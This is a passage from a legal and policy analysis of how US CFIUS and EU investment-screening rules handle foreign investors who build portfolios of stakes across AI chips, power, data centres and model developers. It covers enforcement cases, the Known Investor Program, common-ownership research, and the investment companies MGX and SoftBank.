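President Biden went further in Executive Order 14083, *Ensuring Robust Consideration of Evolving National Security Risks* (2022), which requires CFIUS to consider, "as appropriate", the investor's other acquisitions in a single sector or in related capabilities, services, materials or technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS*, the concern is that an investor might gain control of a technology or sector through a series of deals. The report also notes that China has used American acquisitions to fill gaps in technologies such as semiconductors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) gives the example of a foreign company that may pose a comparatively low threat if it buys one firm in a sector but a much higher threat if it buys several.

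The order refers to acquisitions in "the same, similar, or related" businesses, which suits AI better than "any one type". A chip designer and a data-centre company that uses its processors are plausibly related. A power station is harder to call related, because it sells the same electricity to everyone. But CFIUS must also consider how far the investor is already involved in a supply chain and how concentrated the investor's ownership or control of that chain is. The order names AI, microelectronics and advanced clean energy among the relevant fields. A power station that supplies a large data centre, even a gas-fired one, is part of AI's supply chain in the ordinary sense.

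The order also requires CFIUS to consider an investor's "relevant third-party ties", meaning commercial, investment or other links to foreign companies and governments that might make the deal a threat. Suppose a sovereign fund owns part of the chip designer, and a foreign company that depends on the fund for money owns part of the data centre. CFIUS can consider the two stakes together even if the fund does not control the company.

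The order appears to have survived the change of administration, though a president can revoke a predecessor's order at any time. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed aggregate investment trends among CFIUS's factors and cited the order as their source. This evidence is indirect, but no later order seems to have replaced the original.

The order expressly leaves CFIUS's jurisdiction unchanged, so it does not let the committee review purchases that it could not review before. The White House made the same point and called the listed factors illustrative, adding that CFIUS may consider any security risk that arises from a transaction within its jurisdiction. On that view, CFIUS could already have considered a mixed AI portfolio in 2021. The order mainly makes officials more likely to do so.

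Officials would still need to know what else the investor owns. Under the order, they may ask the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration to analyse an investor's cumulative control or recent deals in the target's industry. For the power plant, that analysis would cover power companies and could easily leave out the chip designer.

The notice that parties file does not fully close this gap. Under the January 2020 text on GovInfo, the parties must disclose whether they, or companies under common control with them, have taken part in a deal previously notified to CFIUS. They must also describe any arrangement among foreign owners to act together in matters affecting the target. No item requires them to list the investor's minority stakes in other industries that were not notified to CFIUS. The buyer's annual report, which the parties must attach, may show some of these stakes,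 and CFIUS can demand more information if it knows what to ask for.

### What CFIUS can do about the other stakes

Suppose the hypothetical government's stake in the power plant comes with a board seat, and the plant supplies the grid. The purchase is then a covered investment, so CFIUS can review it and consider the other three holdings. If the combination is too dangerous, CFIUS can impose conditions on the power-plant purchase or refer it to the President, who can prohibit it.

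Neither CFIUS nor the President can use that review to order the government to sell its 8 per cent of the chip designer. That stake is not reviewable if it carries votes but no control, board role, technical access or other part in decisions. Adding it to a 10 per cent stake in another company does not change this, because CFIUS's tests depend on the investor's rights in a single business. Within one company, CFIUS does look at the total, so a declaration must give the combined votes and economic interest of the investor and its affiliates.

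CFIUS might reach the older stakes by offering to clear the power-plant purchase if the foreign government gives up a right it holds elsewhere, such as an observer's seat at the chip designer. CFIUS can impose conditions only to address a risk that arises from the deal under review, but if the holdings pose a risk only in combination, that risk arises at least partly from the purchase that completes the combination. The government could refuse, abandon the purchase, and keep its seat. Because CFIUS keeps its agreements confidential, outsiders cannot tell how often it has asked for such a concession.

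The sequence of purchases therefore matters. An investor might first take a stake and a board seat in the power plant, then do the same in the chip designer. CFIUS can review both deals, but the portfolio is still small. If the investor then buys a minority stake in an inland data centre that is not a TID US business, this final purchase falls outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, and no review would let officials weigh all three holdings together. CFIUS could guard against this by asking about future plans during the earlier reviews and requiring advance notice of related purchases as a condition of clearance.

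Two other parts of FIRRMA could let CFIUS consider purchases together in narrower cases. One lets it review an arrangement structured to evade the law. This could apply if a fund split one large purchase into several small ones and hid the connection, but not if an investor bought different companies in different years for ordinary reasons. Under the other, CFIUS does not have to accept the parties' own description of a deal, so it could examine whether several purchases under one agreement are a single transaction.

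FIRRMA also lets CFIUS review a change in an investor's rights, even if the investor buys no more shares. For example, if a passive investor with 8 per cent of a TID US business, such as a chip designer, later receives a board seat there, CFIUS can review the change. Buying part of a power plant does not change the investor's rights in the chip designer, even if it makes those rights more useful.

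### Why a cleared deal stays cleared

An investor who files with CFIUS gets lasting protection. According to the regulation on GovInfo, the government may not use its powers against a deal after CFIUS has told the parties in writing that it has finished with the deal or cannot review it, or after the President has announced a decision not to act.

CFIUS can reopen such a deal only if a party gave false or misleading material information, left out material information, or materially breached a mitigation agreement. For a breach, CFIUS must also find that no other remedy is adequate. A later purchase in another company is not a reason to reopen. For example, CFIUS might reopen a deal if the investor hid a stake in a chip designer when asked about it, but not if the investor bought the stake two years after clearance, because it had no stake to disclose during the review.

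This protection is extended by 31 CFR 800.305, under which a foreign investor that CFIUS has cleared to take control of an American business can generally buy more of that business without another review. If CFIUS clears a 40 per cent stake in a data-centre company as a controlling one, the investor can buy the remaining 60 per cent five years later without a new review, even if it has since bought into the company's power supplier and largest tenant.

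The protection does not extend to every company in the investor's group. In one of the regulation's examples, Corporation A makes the original purchase, and Corporation X, which has the same owner, later buys more. CFIUS can review the later purchase because Corporation A does not wholly own Corporation X. A sovereign fund that adds to its stake through a different subsidiary may therefore accidentally open the deal to review. Clearance of a non-controlling stake also does not protect a later purchase that could bring control.

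Under these rules, the government can use a cleared holding as evidence in every later review, but it cannot take that holding away because of what the investor buys next.

### The Commission's opinion on investments "taken together"

Article 8(5) of the European Union's 2026 Regulation specifically addresses the combined effect of separate investments. From 17 January 2028, the European Commission issues an opinion to all member states, where appropriate, if it considers that two or more foreign investments could harm security or public order when "taken together". The investments may be complete or still pending. Until then, a Commission opinion concerns a single investment, because the 2019 Regulation has no equivalent provision.

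Recital 34 gives examples of investments that the Commission might consider together. They may have the same investor, different investors who present similar risks, or the same target, or they may concern the same infrastructure, such as a trans-European energy network. The recital does not require the targets to be in one industry. A sovereign fund's stakes in a chip designer, a power company and a data centre therefore fit the example of a common investor, whether or not they are one "type". Two funds from different countries could fit the example of similar risks if both had to share information with their governments.

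Article 8(5) also sets a lower standard of risk than the ordinary rules. The Commission must normally consider it "likely" that a single investment will cause harm, but it is enough that investments taken together "could" do so. Recital 34 uses "likely" for investments taken together, so an investor might argue for the stricter standard, but the article is the operative text.

### What follows from an opinion

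Suppose a state-controlled fund buys 25 per cent of a Dutch chip designer in March 2028, and the Netherlands approves the purchase. In June 2029 the fund buys 20 per cent of a Portuguese power company and gets two board seats. Portugal does not consider the company critical and does not require approval. In February 2031 the fund applies to buy 30 per cent of a German data-centre company that Germany considers critical.

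Germany must notify the Commission and the other member states because a foreign government controls the fund. The Commission concludes that the fund could pressure a European model developer that uses the Dutch company's chips and the German company's data centres. It sends an opinion to all 27 governments.

Germany receives the opinion before deciding whether to approve the purchase. As with any Commission opinion, it must consider the advice and explain any disagreement. Article 12 also requires it to hold a meeting about the risks if the Commission asks, and to send its explanation within seven days after the decision takes effect. The decision is Germany's alone, so it could approve the purchase against the Commission's advice without breaking the Regulation, provided it had properly considered the opinion.

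The Netherlands has already approved the chip purchase, and nothing in the Regulation allows it to reopen that approval because of the fund's later purchase in Germany. Dutch officials can enforce any conditions attached to the approval, but the opinion does not let them add new ones. National law may allow them to withdraw an approval obtained with false information, but that power would not help here.

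Twenty months have passed since the purchase in Portugal. A member state must be able to review investments of this kind on its own initiative for at least 15 months after completion, so Portugal can act only if its law covers the purchase and allows a longer period. Portugal also never notified the other member states of the investment, and the duties in Article 12 apply to a "notifying Member State". It would therefore receive the opinion but have no clear duty to respond.

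The opinion could change the result in Germany and might prompt a review in Portugal, but it would not directly affect the Dutch approval. Only the Commission looks at all three holdings, and it does not decide any of the cases.

Germany's most useful option may be to approve the fund's purchase on condition that the data-centre company continues to serve the developer on ordinary commercial terms. Article 20 lets a member state require commitments to supply a specific client. The condition would reduce the fund's leverage over the developer without requiring a sale in any country. It would not stop the Dutch chip designer from favouring another customer, and Germany cannot put conditions on a Dutch company's other business.

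### Which investments the Commission can combine

Article 8(5) applies only to "foreign investments", so each holding must give the investor effective participation in its own target. A passive 3 per cent stake in a chip designer does not, even if the investor owns ten such stakes in different companies. The Commission can therefore combine investments that each qualify, but it cannot add up small passive holdings to make a foreign investment.

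An authority can partly get around this limit by counting a supplier's leverage towards effective participation. If a fund controls a data-centre company and buys a small stake in a model developer that rents the company's servers, an authority could count the leverage the fund has as the developer's supplier. The first holding would then help make the second reviewable, which is the closest either regime comes to considering a portfolio as a whole. The fund could still argue, as could any supplier that buys shares in a customer, that its influence comes from the contract and not from the shares.

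The procedure creates a second difficulty. Article 8 is headed "Comments and opinions on notified foreign investments", and the deadlines for Commission opinions run from the day a member state notifies an investment. Article 8(5) itself doesn't mention notification, and no court has considered whether it covers investments that nobody notified. The most sensible reading is that a new notification can prompt the Commission to examine an investor's other holdings, including unnotified ones. A stricter reading would limit the opinion to notified investments, which would exclude the Portuguese power company.

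A third limit will affect portfolios that investors are building now, because the Regulation does not cover investments completed by 17 January 2028. If the fund had bought into the Dutch chip designer in 2027, it could argue that the purchase cannot be one of the "two or more" investments in an opinion. If that argument succeeded, the Commission could count only the Portuguese and German purchases. German officials could still consider the Dutch stake as background, since a screening decision must take account of "all circumstances" of the investment under review.

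The Commission will also have more information about some investors than others. It is building a secure database, shared with member states, of investments notified since October 2020. State-controlled investors in the common minimum scope should appear there regularly after January 2028. But a private investor could buy into several AI suppliers without appearing there if national authorities approved each purchase after a short review and saw no risk for other countries.

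### Risk assessments, guidelines and German voting rules

The Commission can also carry out risk assessments of specific sectors, technologies, companies or foreign investors under Article 19(4), which may prove more useful for examining influence across sectors. It could assess a sovereign fund as a whole, including how the fund's holdings in chips, energy and data centres fit together. Because such an assessment would cover the investor rather than a particular purchase, the Commission could plausibly include passive stakes and those acquired before 2028.

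The Commission must put these assessments in the shared database, and member states may, but need not, take them into account. An official in a small country who is reviewing a small stake in a power company could then learn that the same investor owns a large share of the data centres in a neighbouring country. The assessment gives the official no extra power over the purchase.

In December 2025 the European Commission promised guidelines for national authorities that would cover "the potential cumulative risk of multiple investments". It gave no date, and said the guidelines would draw on experience with the 2019 Regulation.

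Guidelines could settle practical matters that the Regulation leaves open, though they cannot widen the definition of a foreign investment or let a government reopen an approval. The most important of these matters is whether an authority should ask every investor to list its holdings in the target's suppliers and customers. The standard notification to other member states includes the investor's ownership structure and corporate group, along with the target's alternative providers. A minority stake in another company might appear in none of these, and an authority that does not know about the stake cannot consider it together with the new investment.

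Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance adds together the votes that investors controlled by the same non-EU state hold in a German company. If two funds controlled by the same Gulf state buy into a German chip designer together, one taking 12 per cent of the votes and the other 9 per cent, their combined 21 per cent passes the 20 per cent threshold. Without this rule, a government could stay below the threshold by dividing its shares between two agencies.

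The German rule adds together the stakes that related owners hold in one company, but not the stakes that one owner holds in several companies. If the same state held 12 per cent of the chip designer and 9 per cent of a data-centre company, Germany would count the two holdings separately.

### What the research on common ownership shows

Screening law largely assumes that small stakes without special rights are harmless, however many one investor holds. Economists have tested a related assumption in research on common ownership, where the same investors hold stakes in competing companies. An airline that cuts fares to win passengers from a rival may hurt shareholders who also own part of the rival. Its managers might therefore compete less hard, even if no shareholder asks them to.

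Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, looked for this effect in American air fares between 2001 and 2014. They started from a standard measure of market concentration, which adds the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. If two airlines each have half of a route, the measure is 50² + 50², or 5,000. A modified version adds an amount for overlapping ownership. If the same investors own both airlines in the same proportions, that amount is 5,000 and the total is 10,000, the same as if one airline had the whole route.

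In practice the overlap was only partial, but it still increased concentration by about ten times the 200 points that American merger guidelines then presumed likely to enhance market power. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. They also studied the asset manager BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which combined two large sets of airline shares for reasons that had little to do with airlines. Fares rose more on the routes where the purchase increased the overlap more.

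Other economists dispute the result. Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and colleagues (2017), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, used a different model of airline pricing and found no evidence that common ownership raised fares. The modified measure depends on market shares as well as on who owns the airlines, and Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, traced its correlation with fares to the market shares. An airline's share of a route can move with fares for many reasons, so the correlation may be only weak evidence about the effect of shareholders. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu have defended their work, and the dispute is unresolved.

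Even if the original result is right, it does not apply directly to AI. Airlines on the same route are rivals, and their common owners gain when they all charge more. A data-centre company supplies a model developer, so a higher rent helps the data-centre company and hurts the developer.

A common owner's interests in that case depend on the size of its stakes. Suppose a fund owns 10 per cent of a data-centre company and 30 per cent of a developer. If the data-centre company gives the developer a $10 million discount, the fund loses $1 million through one holding and gains $3 million through the other, a net gain of $2 million. But the data-centre company's other shareholders, who hold 90 per cent of its shares, lose $9 million, so the fund may lack the power to secure the discount even though it would benefit.

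A foreign government's motives also differ from those of the asset managers in the airline research, who want financial returns. A government might accept a loss to delay a rival country's AI developer. Airline executives who know only that their shareholders also own stock in other airlines can guess what those shareholders would like. Executives are less likely to guess what a foreign government would like, and much less likely to want it themselves. The government would probably have to ask for such a delay, and a request leaves more evidence than a general softening of competition.

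The airline research therefore gives a reason to doubt that small stakes are always harmless, but it cannot show that a particular AI portfolio is dangerous. Economists could not easily repeat the study for AI, because a few AI developers negotiate confidential contracts with a few suppliers, whereas airlines publish fares on thousands of routes.

### Whether governments should review whole portfolios

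Investors would object that portfolio review has no natural limit. Almost every company uses electricity and many now use AI, so an official could connect nearly any two holdings. Investors cannot tell from terms such as "related" businesses in the American order, or the "characteristics" of investments in Article 8(5), which holdings can be considered together. A pension fund with shares in 3,000 companies could not reasonably explain how each one affects the others every time it makes an investment.

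The objection is most persuasive against a power to reopen cleared deals. An investor pays more for a company, and a bank lends more against it, when nobody expects the government to force a sale. If a purchase in 2031 could undo an approval from 2028, every approval would be provisional for as long as the investor kept investing. The company in the older deal would also suffer for a later purchase it had no part in. The largest funds might become the riskiest backers for an AI developer, because they have the most other holdings.

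Using an investor's portfolio as evidence in a new review burdens the investor much less. The investor knows what it owns, can predict that officials will care about a stake in the target's main supplier, and can abandon the purchase if the conditions are too strict, without putting its earlier investments at risk. It is also fair to treat two buyers of the same shares differently when one already owns the supplier, because the purchase gives that buyer something the other doesn't get.

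An investor has a right to be heard before a member state imposes conditions or a prohibition, and can challenge the decision in court. But Article 19(4) gives the investor no right to see or correct a European risk assessment about it, which officials in 27 countries may then read. A mistake about who controls a fund could therefore affect the fund's screening in several countries. A government that relies on an assessment should at least disclose its main findings to the investor, with any secret material removed.

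Both regimes could make better use of information about an investor's other holdings without reviewing all of them. They could require an investor filing for a purchase in AI or its supply chain to list any stake of 5 per cent or more, voting or non-voting, in the target's main suppliers and customers. Most large investors could compile this list from their own records and the target's list of contracts. The 5 per cent threshold would exclude most ordinary diversified holdings. Norway's sovereign fund, for example, owns on average about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed companies.

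Such a list would not help with the inland data centre that completes a portfolio, because that purchase would produce no filing. Even if CFIUS added the largest data centres to its infrastructure list, it could still review a stake only if the investor had a board seat or another of the listed rights. CFIUS would need a new law to review a stake without those rights on the basis of the investor's other holdings, since Congress wrote the rights test into FIRRMA.

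## How authorities find hidden owners and enforce conditions

Screening authorities learn about most investments from the companies involved, but they have to find the rest themselves. When they approve an investment with conditions, someone has to check for years that the investor complies. Both jobs are harder when investors hold small stakes through several companies.

### Filed and unfiled deals in 2025

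CFIUS assessed 140 declarations in 2025, and the parties described only 51 of them as mandatory. Investors from China accounted for 33 of the 207 notices, the most of any country, and investors from the United Arab Emirates accounted for 18.

Parties withdrew 61 notices, 58 of them after the investigation stage had begun. In most cases CFIUS had told the parties that the deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's conditions. CFIUS applied conditions for 25 notices, about 12 per cent of the total. Some of these conditions were temporary or covered deals that the parties had agreed to abandon. The share was 23 per cent in 2022 and 21 per cent in 2023, according to Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*.

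CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody filed. Its leads come from other agencies, classified reporting, public tips, the news, Congress, commercial databases and companies that report themselves. In 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of possible cases and investigated 90 of them to decide which to pursue. It opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing in nine. In two other cases, the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it made a formal request.

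About one inquiry in six therefore led to a filing. CFIUS does not explain how the others ended. Many of those deals were probably harmless, and some may have fallen outside its jurisdiction. For example, CFIUS could identify the foreign owner of a non-voting stake with no special rights and still end its inquiry without a review.

Two law-firm summaries allow a comparison with the previous year. *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* gives the 2024 figures for unfiled deals, and *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* gives the figure for site visits.

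| CFIUS activity | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiled deals investigated | 98 | 90 |
| Official inquiries opened | 76 | 62 |
| Filings requested | 12 | 9 |
| Site visits to check compliance with conditions | 79 | 40 |

Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) suggests that the government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 contributed to the fall in inquiries. A six-week shutdown is too short to explain why site visits fell by half.

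CFIUS's sources are better suited to finding takeovers than layered stakes. A newspaper may report the sale of a chip plant, but it is unlikely to learn that a fund's limited partner can send an observer to a start-up's board. Commercial databases have a similar weakness. Each year, CFIUS must study investment from countries that boycott Israel, which in 2025 included Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. If nobody has filed a deal and no agency has examined it, the study includes it only when a commercial database shows that the investor owns at least half of the company.

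### Questions, subpoenas and penalties

A rule that took effect on 26 December 2024 gave CFIUS more power to question people about unfiled deals. Previously, it could ask the parties for information to decide whether it had jurisdiction. Now it can also ask whether the deal may raise security concerns and whether the parties should have filed it. It can put these questions to people outside the deal, and it can issue subpoenas more easily.

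These powers are useful for layered investments because the buyer is often the least helpful source of information. CFIUS can ask an American fund manager for the names of its limited partners, or a start-up for its side agreements with shareholders. It would have more trouble enforcing a subpoena against a holding company in the Cayman Islands with no American assets. The start-up may not know who owns the holding company.

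The same rule raised the maximum penalty for a material misstatement or omission from $250,000 to $5 million per violation. An investor that fails to make a mandatory filing can now owe up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. For a breach of a later mitigation agreement, the maximum can also depend on the value of the violator's interest in the American company.

Penalties do little to reveal small AI investments, because most of these investments do not require a filing. In those cases, an investor who does not file risks only a later review, which could force it to sell. In 2025, CFIUS formally found two failures to make a mandatory filing, but its account of that year's enforcement mentions no new fines. It had imposed five civil penalties in 2024, according to the *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*.

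### HieFo and EMCORE

HieFo paid EMCORE about $2.9 million for its chip business in April 2024, and neither company filed the deal with CFIUS. The business made chips from indium phosphide, a material used in the lasers that send data over optical fibre, including inside data centres. CFIUS's team for unfiled deals found the purchase. The Treasury said HieFo's ownership created a risk that others could gain access to EMCORE's know-how and that chips could be diverted from the United States.

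President Trump's order of 2 January 2026 gave HieFo 180 days to sell the assets it had bought from EMCORE. The purchase price was low, so other investors cannot assume that CFIUS looks only at large deals. But this purchase was fairly easy to discover, because EMCORE was publicly traded and had to tell its shareholders about important sales, and because one Chinese citizen controlled the buyer. If he had instead invested in a Delaware fund that bought 8 per cent of a private chip start-up, neither the fund nor the start-up would normally have had to name him in public.

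HieFo also ran the business for twenty months before the order, and a forced sale cannot recover any technical knowledge transferred during that time.

Other unfiled deals have been reversed even later, because CFIUS's power to call them in for review never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes. In July 2025 the President ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video-wall equipment, more than five years after Suirui bought it.

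### What the Known Investor Program would ask

The Known Investor Program is the planned fast track for investors who file often. The Treasury announced it in May 2025 and began a pilot with a sample of frequent filers later that year. In February 2026 it published draft entry criteria and asked for comments by 18 March. The program had not launched by the end of 2026, and Fitzgerald reported that it would launch in 2027.

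To qualify under the draft, an investor must have submitted at least three separate deals to CFIUS in the past three years and expect to submit another within twelve months. In the past five years, CFIUS must not have found that the investor or its parent made a material misstatement or broke a material term of a mitigation agreement. Other tests concern ties to "adversary countries", which are the six countries covered by the American data-security rules, including China and Russia. They exclude an investor if:

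- its headquarters, or its parent's, is in an adversary country;
- an adversary government, or a company on certain US restricted lists, directly or indirectly holds more than 10 per cent of it or can appoint one of its directors;
- any other company based in an adversary country, or any national of one, holds more than 25 per cent of it;
- any of its directors or senior officers is a national of an adversary country or mainly lives there.

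An investor that passes these tests would complete a questionnaire. It would have to name everyone who directly or indirectly holds more than 5 per cent of its votes or economic value, and explain any rights that foreign governments have over it. It would also report which shareholders regularly attend meetings and how many votes a decision needs. These answers could show that a shareholder with 30 per cent has control in practice because the others stay away.

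The main benefit of joining the programme is that officials would already know the investor when a filing arrived. Joining would not change CFIUS's jurisdiction over the investor or guarantee approval.

### Whether layered ownership could pass through

*Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that investment between allies can indirectly give hostile parties access to strategic assets. In its example, a German pharmaceutical company wanted to buy another German company with American operations, and CFIUS flagged the deal because the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese investment firm.

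The draft criteria would probably exclude that buyer because of its parent's headquarters, but they may miss a slightly different structure. Suppose a private Chinese company owns 45 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns all of the investor applying. The Chinese company is not a parent under the CFIUS definition, because it owns less than half of the holding company. The 10 per cent test does not apply if the Chinese company is neither state-owned nor on a restricted list. The 25 per cent test covers private owners but, unlike the 10 per cent test, does not include the words "directly or indirectly", so on a narrow reading the investor would qualify. Three unrelated Chinese companies with 20 per cent each would also fall below the 25 per cent threshold, even though together they would own most of the investor.

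The questionnaire provides some protection because investors would have to disclose all of these owners, including indirect ones, and certify that their answers are complete and accurate. Officials could then treat the ownership as a risk in any later review. The Treasury Department says checking an investor's independence from foreign adversaries will be central to the programme. The Treasury could close most of the gap by adding "directly or indirectly" to the 25 per cent test and counting related holdings together.

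Swift and Soh's more basic objection is that a voluntary programme does nothing about investors who stay out of it. They cite the Chinese group Fosun, which in 2015 acquired Wright USA, an insurer of American intelligence officials, through what they describe as an opaque web of shell companies. CFIUS examined the deal only after Fosun had gained access to the insurer's records. An owner who wanted to avoid notice would have no reason to join a programme that begins with an ownership questionnaire. The programme could still help indirectly if it saved CFIUS enough time on familiar investors to open more inquiries into unfamiliar ones.

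### Tracing owners across European borders

A European authority must collect standard information before it notifies other governments of an investment. Article 15 of the EU's 2026 Regulation requires the investor's ownership structure, the name and address of its beneficial owner, if any, and the source of the funding. The authority must also describe who owns the target before and after the investment.

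The host country can request this information from anyone in the chain of control above the investor or the target, who normally has 15 days to reply. It must take reasonable steps to check an answer if it has reasonable grounds to doubt it. The chain of control may leave out some people who matter, such as a limited partner that supplies 60 per cent of a fund's money but has no control over the fund. The authority could still ask the fund's manager about the limited partner, but Article 15 does not clearly let it question the limited partner directly.

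Article 16 lets the host country ask another member state to gather information from a person or company there. A Polish authority tracing a buyer through Luxembourg could send its questions to the Luxembourg government or ask the Commission to collect the answers, though Luxembourg could object to the Commission's involvement. The information must be "strictly necessary" for the assessment, and the government that receives the request must try to obtain it but need not succeed. Article 16 gives no power over people or companies outside the EU, such as a trustee in Dubai or a bank in Singapore.

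The Commission must set up its shared database by 17 July 2027, and member states have until 17 January 2028 to add the outcomes of their earlier cases. For new cases, they must record whether they approved, restricted or prohibited the investment. They may also choose to report serious or repeated breaches of conditions.

How useful the database is for layered structures will depend on how officials can search it. A sovereign fund might use a different special purpose vehicle for each purchase, so a search for one vehicle's name would miss the others. After a decision, a member state must record the investor's name and registration number, but the beneficial owner's name comes from the original notification. The Commission should therefore link investments that share a beneficial owner, even if countries spell the owner's name differently.

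### How far back European authorities can look

Each EU member state sets its own time limit for reviewing a completed investment. If the investor needed prior approval but did not seek it, Article 4(5) requires the state to allow at least 24 months for a review and decision. If the investment did not need prior approval, Article 4(4) requires a limit between 15 months and five years.

The HieFo order came twenty months after the sale. In a European country that allowed only the minimum time, that would have been four months before the deadline if the purchase had needed approval, and five months after it if not. No member state could have acted on Suirui's purchase of Jupiter unless that purchase had needed prior approval.

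Time limits give honest investors certainty, but a fixed limit lets an investor escape review by hiding the real owner for long enough. Article 4(5) sets no maximum, so a member state could start the 24 months when it discovers the concealed owner, but only for investments that needed prior approval, such as those in chip designers. A minority stake in a data centre that the government had not designated as critical would still be safe from review after five years at most.

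Reviews in the EU seldom end in a prohibition. According to the Commission, member states handled 3,136 cases in 2024 and formally screened about 41 per cent of them. Of the screened cases they decided, they approved 86 per cent without conditions and 9 per cent with conditions, and prohibited about 1 per cent. Investors withdrew the rest. Member states therefore usually deal with a risky investment by imposing conditions, as the United States does.

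### Why ownership registers help less than expected

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic planned registers that would show who really owns companies. A 2018 EU anti-money-laundering directive required member states to open theirs to the public. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement on 22 November 2022, in a case brought against Luxembourg's register. It held that public access seriously interfered with privacy and the protection of personal data, and went beyond what was necessary to fight money laundering.

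Luxembourg and the Netherlands, both common places to set up holding companies, soon closed their registers to the public. Authorities that fight money laundering kept their access. A 2024 directive also gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate financial crime. But journalists, who supply some of the leads that screening authorities use, can no longer look up any company they choose.

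The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury's FinCEN. The register was not meant to be public, but national-security agencies could use it. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, and they do not have to name American owners.

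Swift and Soh say the exemption covers more than 99 per cent of the companies Congress meant to include. They cite FinCEN's 2022 rule, but the exemption for American companies came from the 2025 change. A Delaware vehicle that holds a stake in an AI developer now does not have to report its owners to FinCEN. They want the government to enforce the original law fully, which would give CFIUS a quick way to check whether a company that looks American has a foreign owner.

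Full registers would still omit much of what matters for layered AI investments. They generally record people who own at least 25 per cent of a company or control it in some other way, so a shareholder with 20 per cent and no control would not appear. They are also designed to record human owners, and a sovereign wealth fund has none. European companies that cannot identify such a person generally record their senior managers instead. Registers do not show side letters, non-voting shares held by others, or who can block the removal of a fund's manager. They would help more in a case like Fosun's, where the buyer owned the whole company, than with a sovereign fund that holds 8 per cent.

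### Which conditions someone can check

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions. It made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six agreements or conditions. Companies also send regular reports and must disclose violations, independent auditors check their records, and some companies employ a government-approved security officer.

The largest CFIUS fine made public so far was for breaching such an agreement. T-Mobile US, whose main owner is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed one in 2018 so that it could merge with Sprint. In 2020 and 2021, it failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly. CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty in 2024. It could eventually establish the breach because there were incidents to investigate, but an investor who quietly influences a company may leave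 no similar evidence.

| Condition | Likely evidence of a breach | Who might notice first |
|---|---|---|
| The investor gives up votes or a board seat | Shareholder and board records | The company or its auditor |
| The company keeps its network separate from the investor's | System settings and access logs | The security officer |
| The company keeps supplying a named customer | Late or missing deliveries | The customer |
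| The investor's teams do not share information | Messages and files inside the investor | Possibly nobody outside it |
| The investor does not try to influence the company | Private conversations | The company's managers |

Supply commitments are among the easiest promises to enforce, because a customer that loses its computing power will complain. An investor's promise to stay passive is among the hardest, because the managers who could report a breach may depend on that investor for the next round of funding. CFIUS can restrict communications between an investor and a company and require a record of every meeting. These records help against a formal request to change suppliers, but they will not capture an informal hint made at a conference.

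Suppose a sovereign fund owns part of a data-centre company and part of a model developer that rents its servers. The fund promises an information barrier, meaning that the teams handling the two investments will not share information. An auditor can check that the teams use separate files, if the agreement allows access to the fund's offices. But both teams may report to the same investment committee, which needs to understand both companies before it puts more money into either. The barrier would then fail for the fund's largest decisions, unless different people made them for each company.

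### Monitoring one investor in several companies

Each American agreement covers a particular deal, and different agencies may monitor different agreements. Since 2019, the Treasury has assigned itself and at least one other agency to monitor each new agreement, so it should have the files on all of an investor's recent agreements. This gives CFIUS a better view of an investor's conduct than any single company has. But CFIUS has no agreement to monitor if it never reviewed a stake or approved it without conditions.

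Monitoring is more fragmented in Europe. Article 14(6) requires EU member states to try to cooperate when a condition depends on companies in more than one country, but each state follows its own law. If a fund breaks a promise in the Netherlands, Portugal may not find out, because the Netherlands does not have to report the breach in the shared database.

Investors have some reason to comply even when officials cannot watch them closely. A large sovereign fund expects to make many more investments, and under the draft criteria a serious breach would exclude it from the Known Investor Program for five years. Such a breach could also lead CFIUS to reopen an approved deal. These threats matter less to an investor who plans only one purchase, or to a government that values influence over a particular developer more than future access to the American market.

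President Trump's 2025 investment memorandum called for conditions that companies can complete within a set time, in place of permanent and costly obligations. Such conditions work well for moving servers or selling a subsidiary, but not for a promise to stay passive, which an investor can break for as long as it owns the shares. A permanent limit on the investor's rights is better than such a promise. CFIUS could require the investor to give up its board seat and any right to technical information, and to get approval before acquiring new rights.

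If an investor needs to keep some access, CFIUS could appoint one independent auditor for all the investor's agreements involving related AI companies. The auditor would keep a list of who at the fund receives information from each company and check whether any name appears more than once. CFIUS already uses outside auditors, so this would mainly require it to coordinate their work. The auditor could not detect every private conversation, but it could find a board representative who sits in on decisions about a competitor or supplier.

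## Two real portfolios tested against the rules

Two foreign investors already hold stakes in several of the industries AI depends on. MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, owns parts of three rival model developers and a large data-centre company. SoftBank, a listed Japanese group, has a big stake in OpenAI and controls chip and data-centre businesses. MGX is backed by a foreign state and SoftBank is not, so the same stake in a company can create different legal duties for each.

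### Who directs MGX

Abu Dhabi launched MGX in 2024 with the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs it, according to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. He also chairs G42, and he is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. A screening authority would not have to trace MGX's ownership and control far to find a government, though these ties don't prove that he has used an investment for a political purpose.

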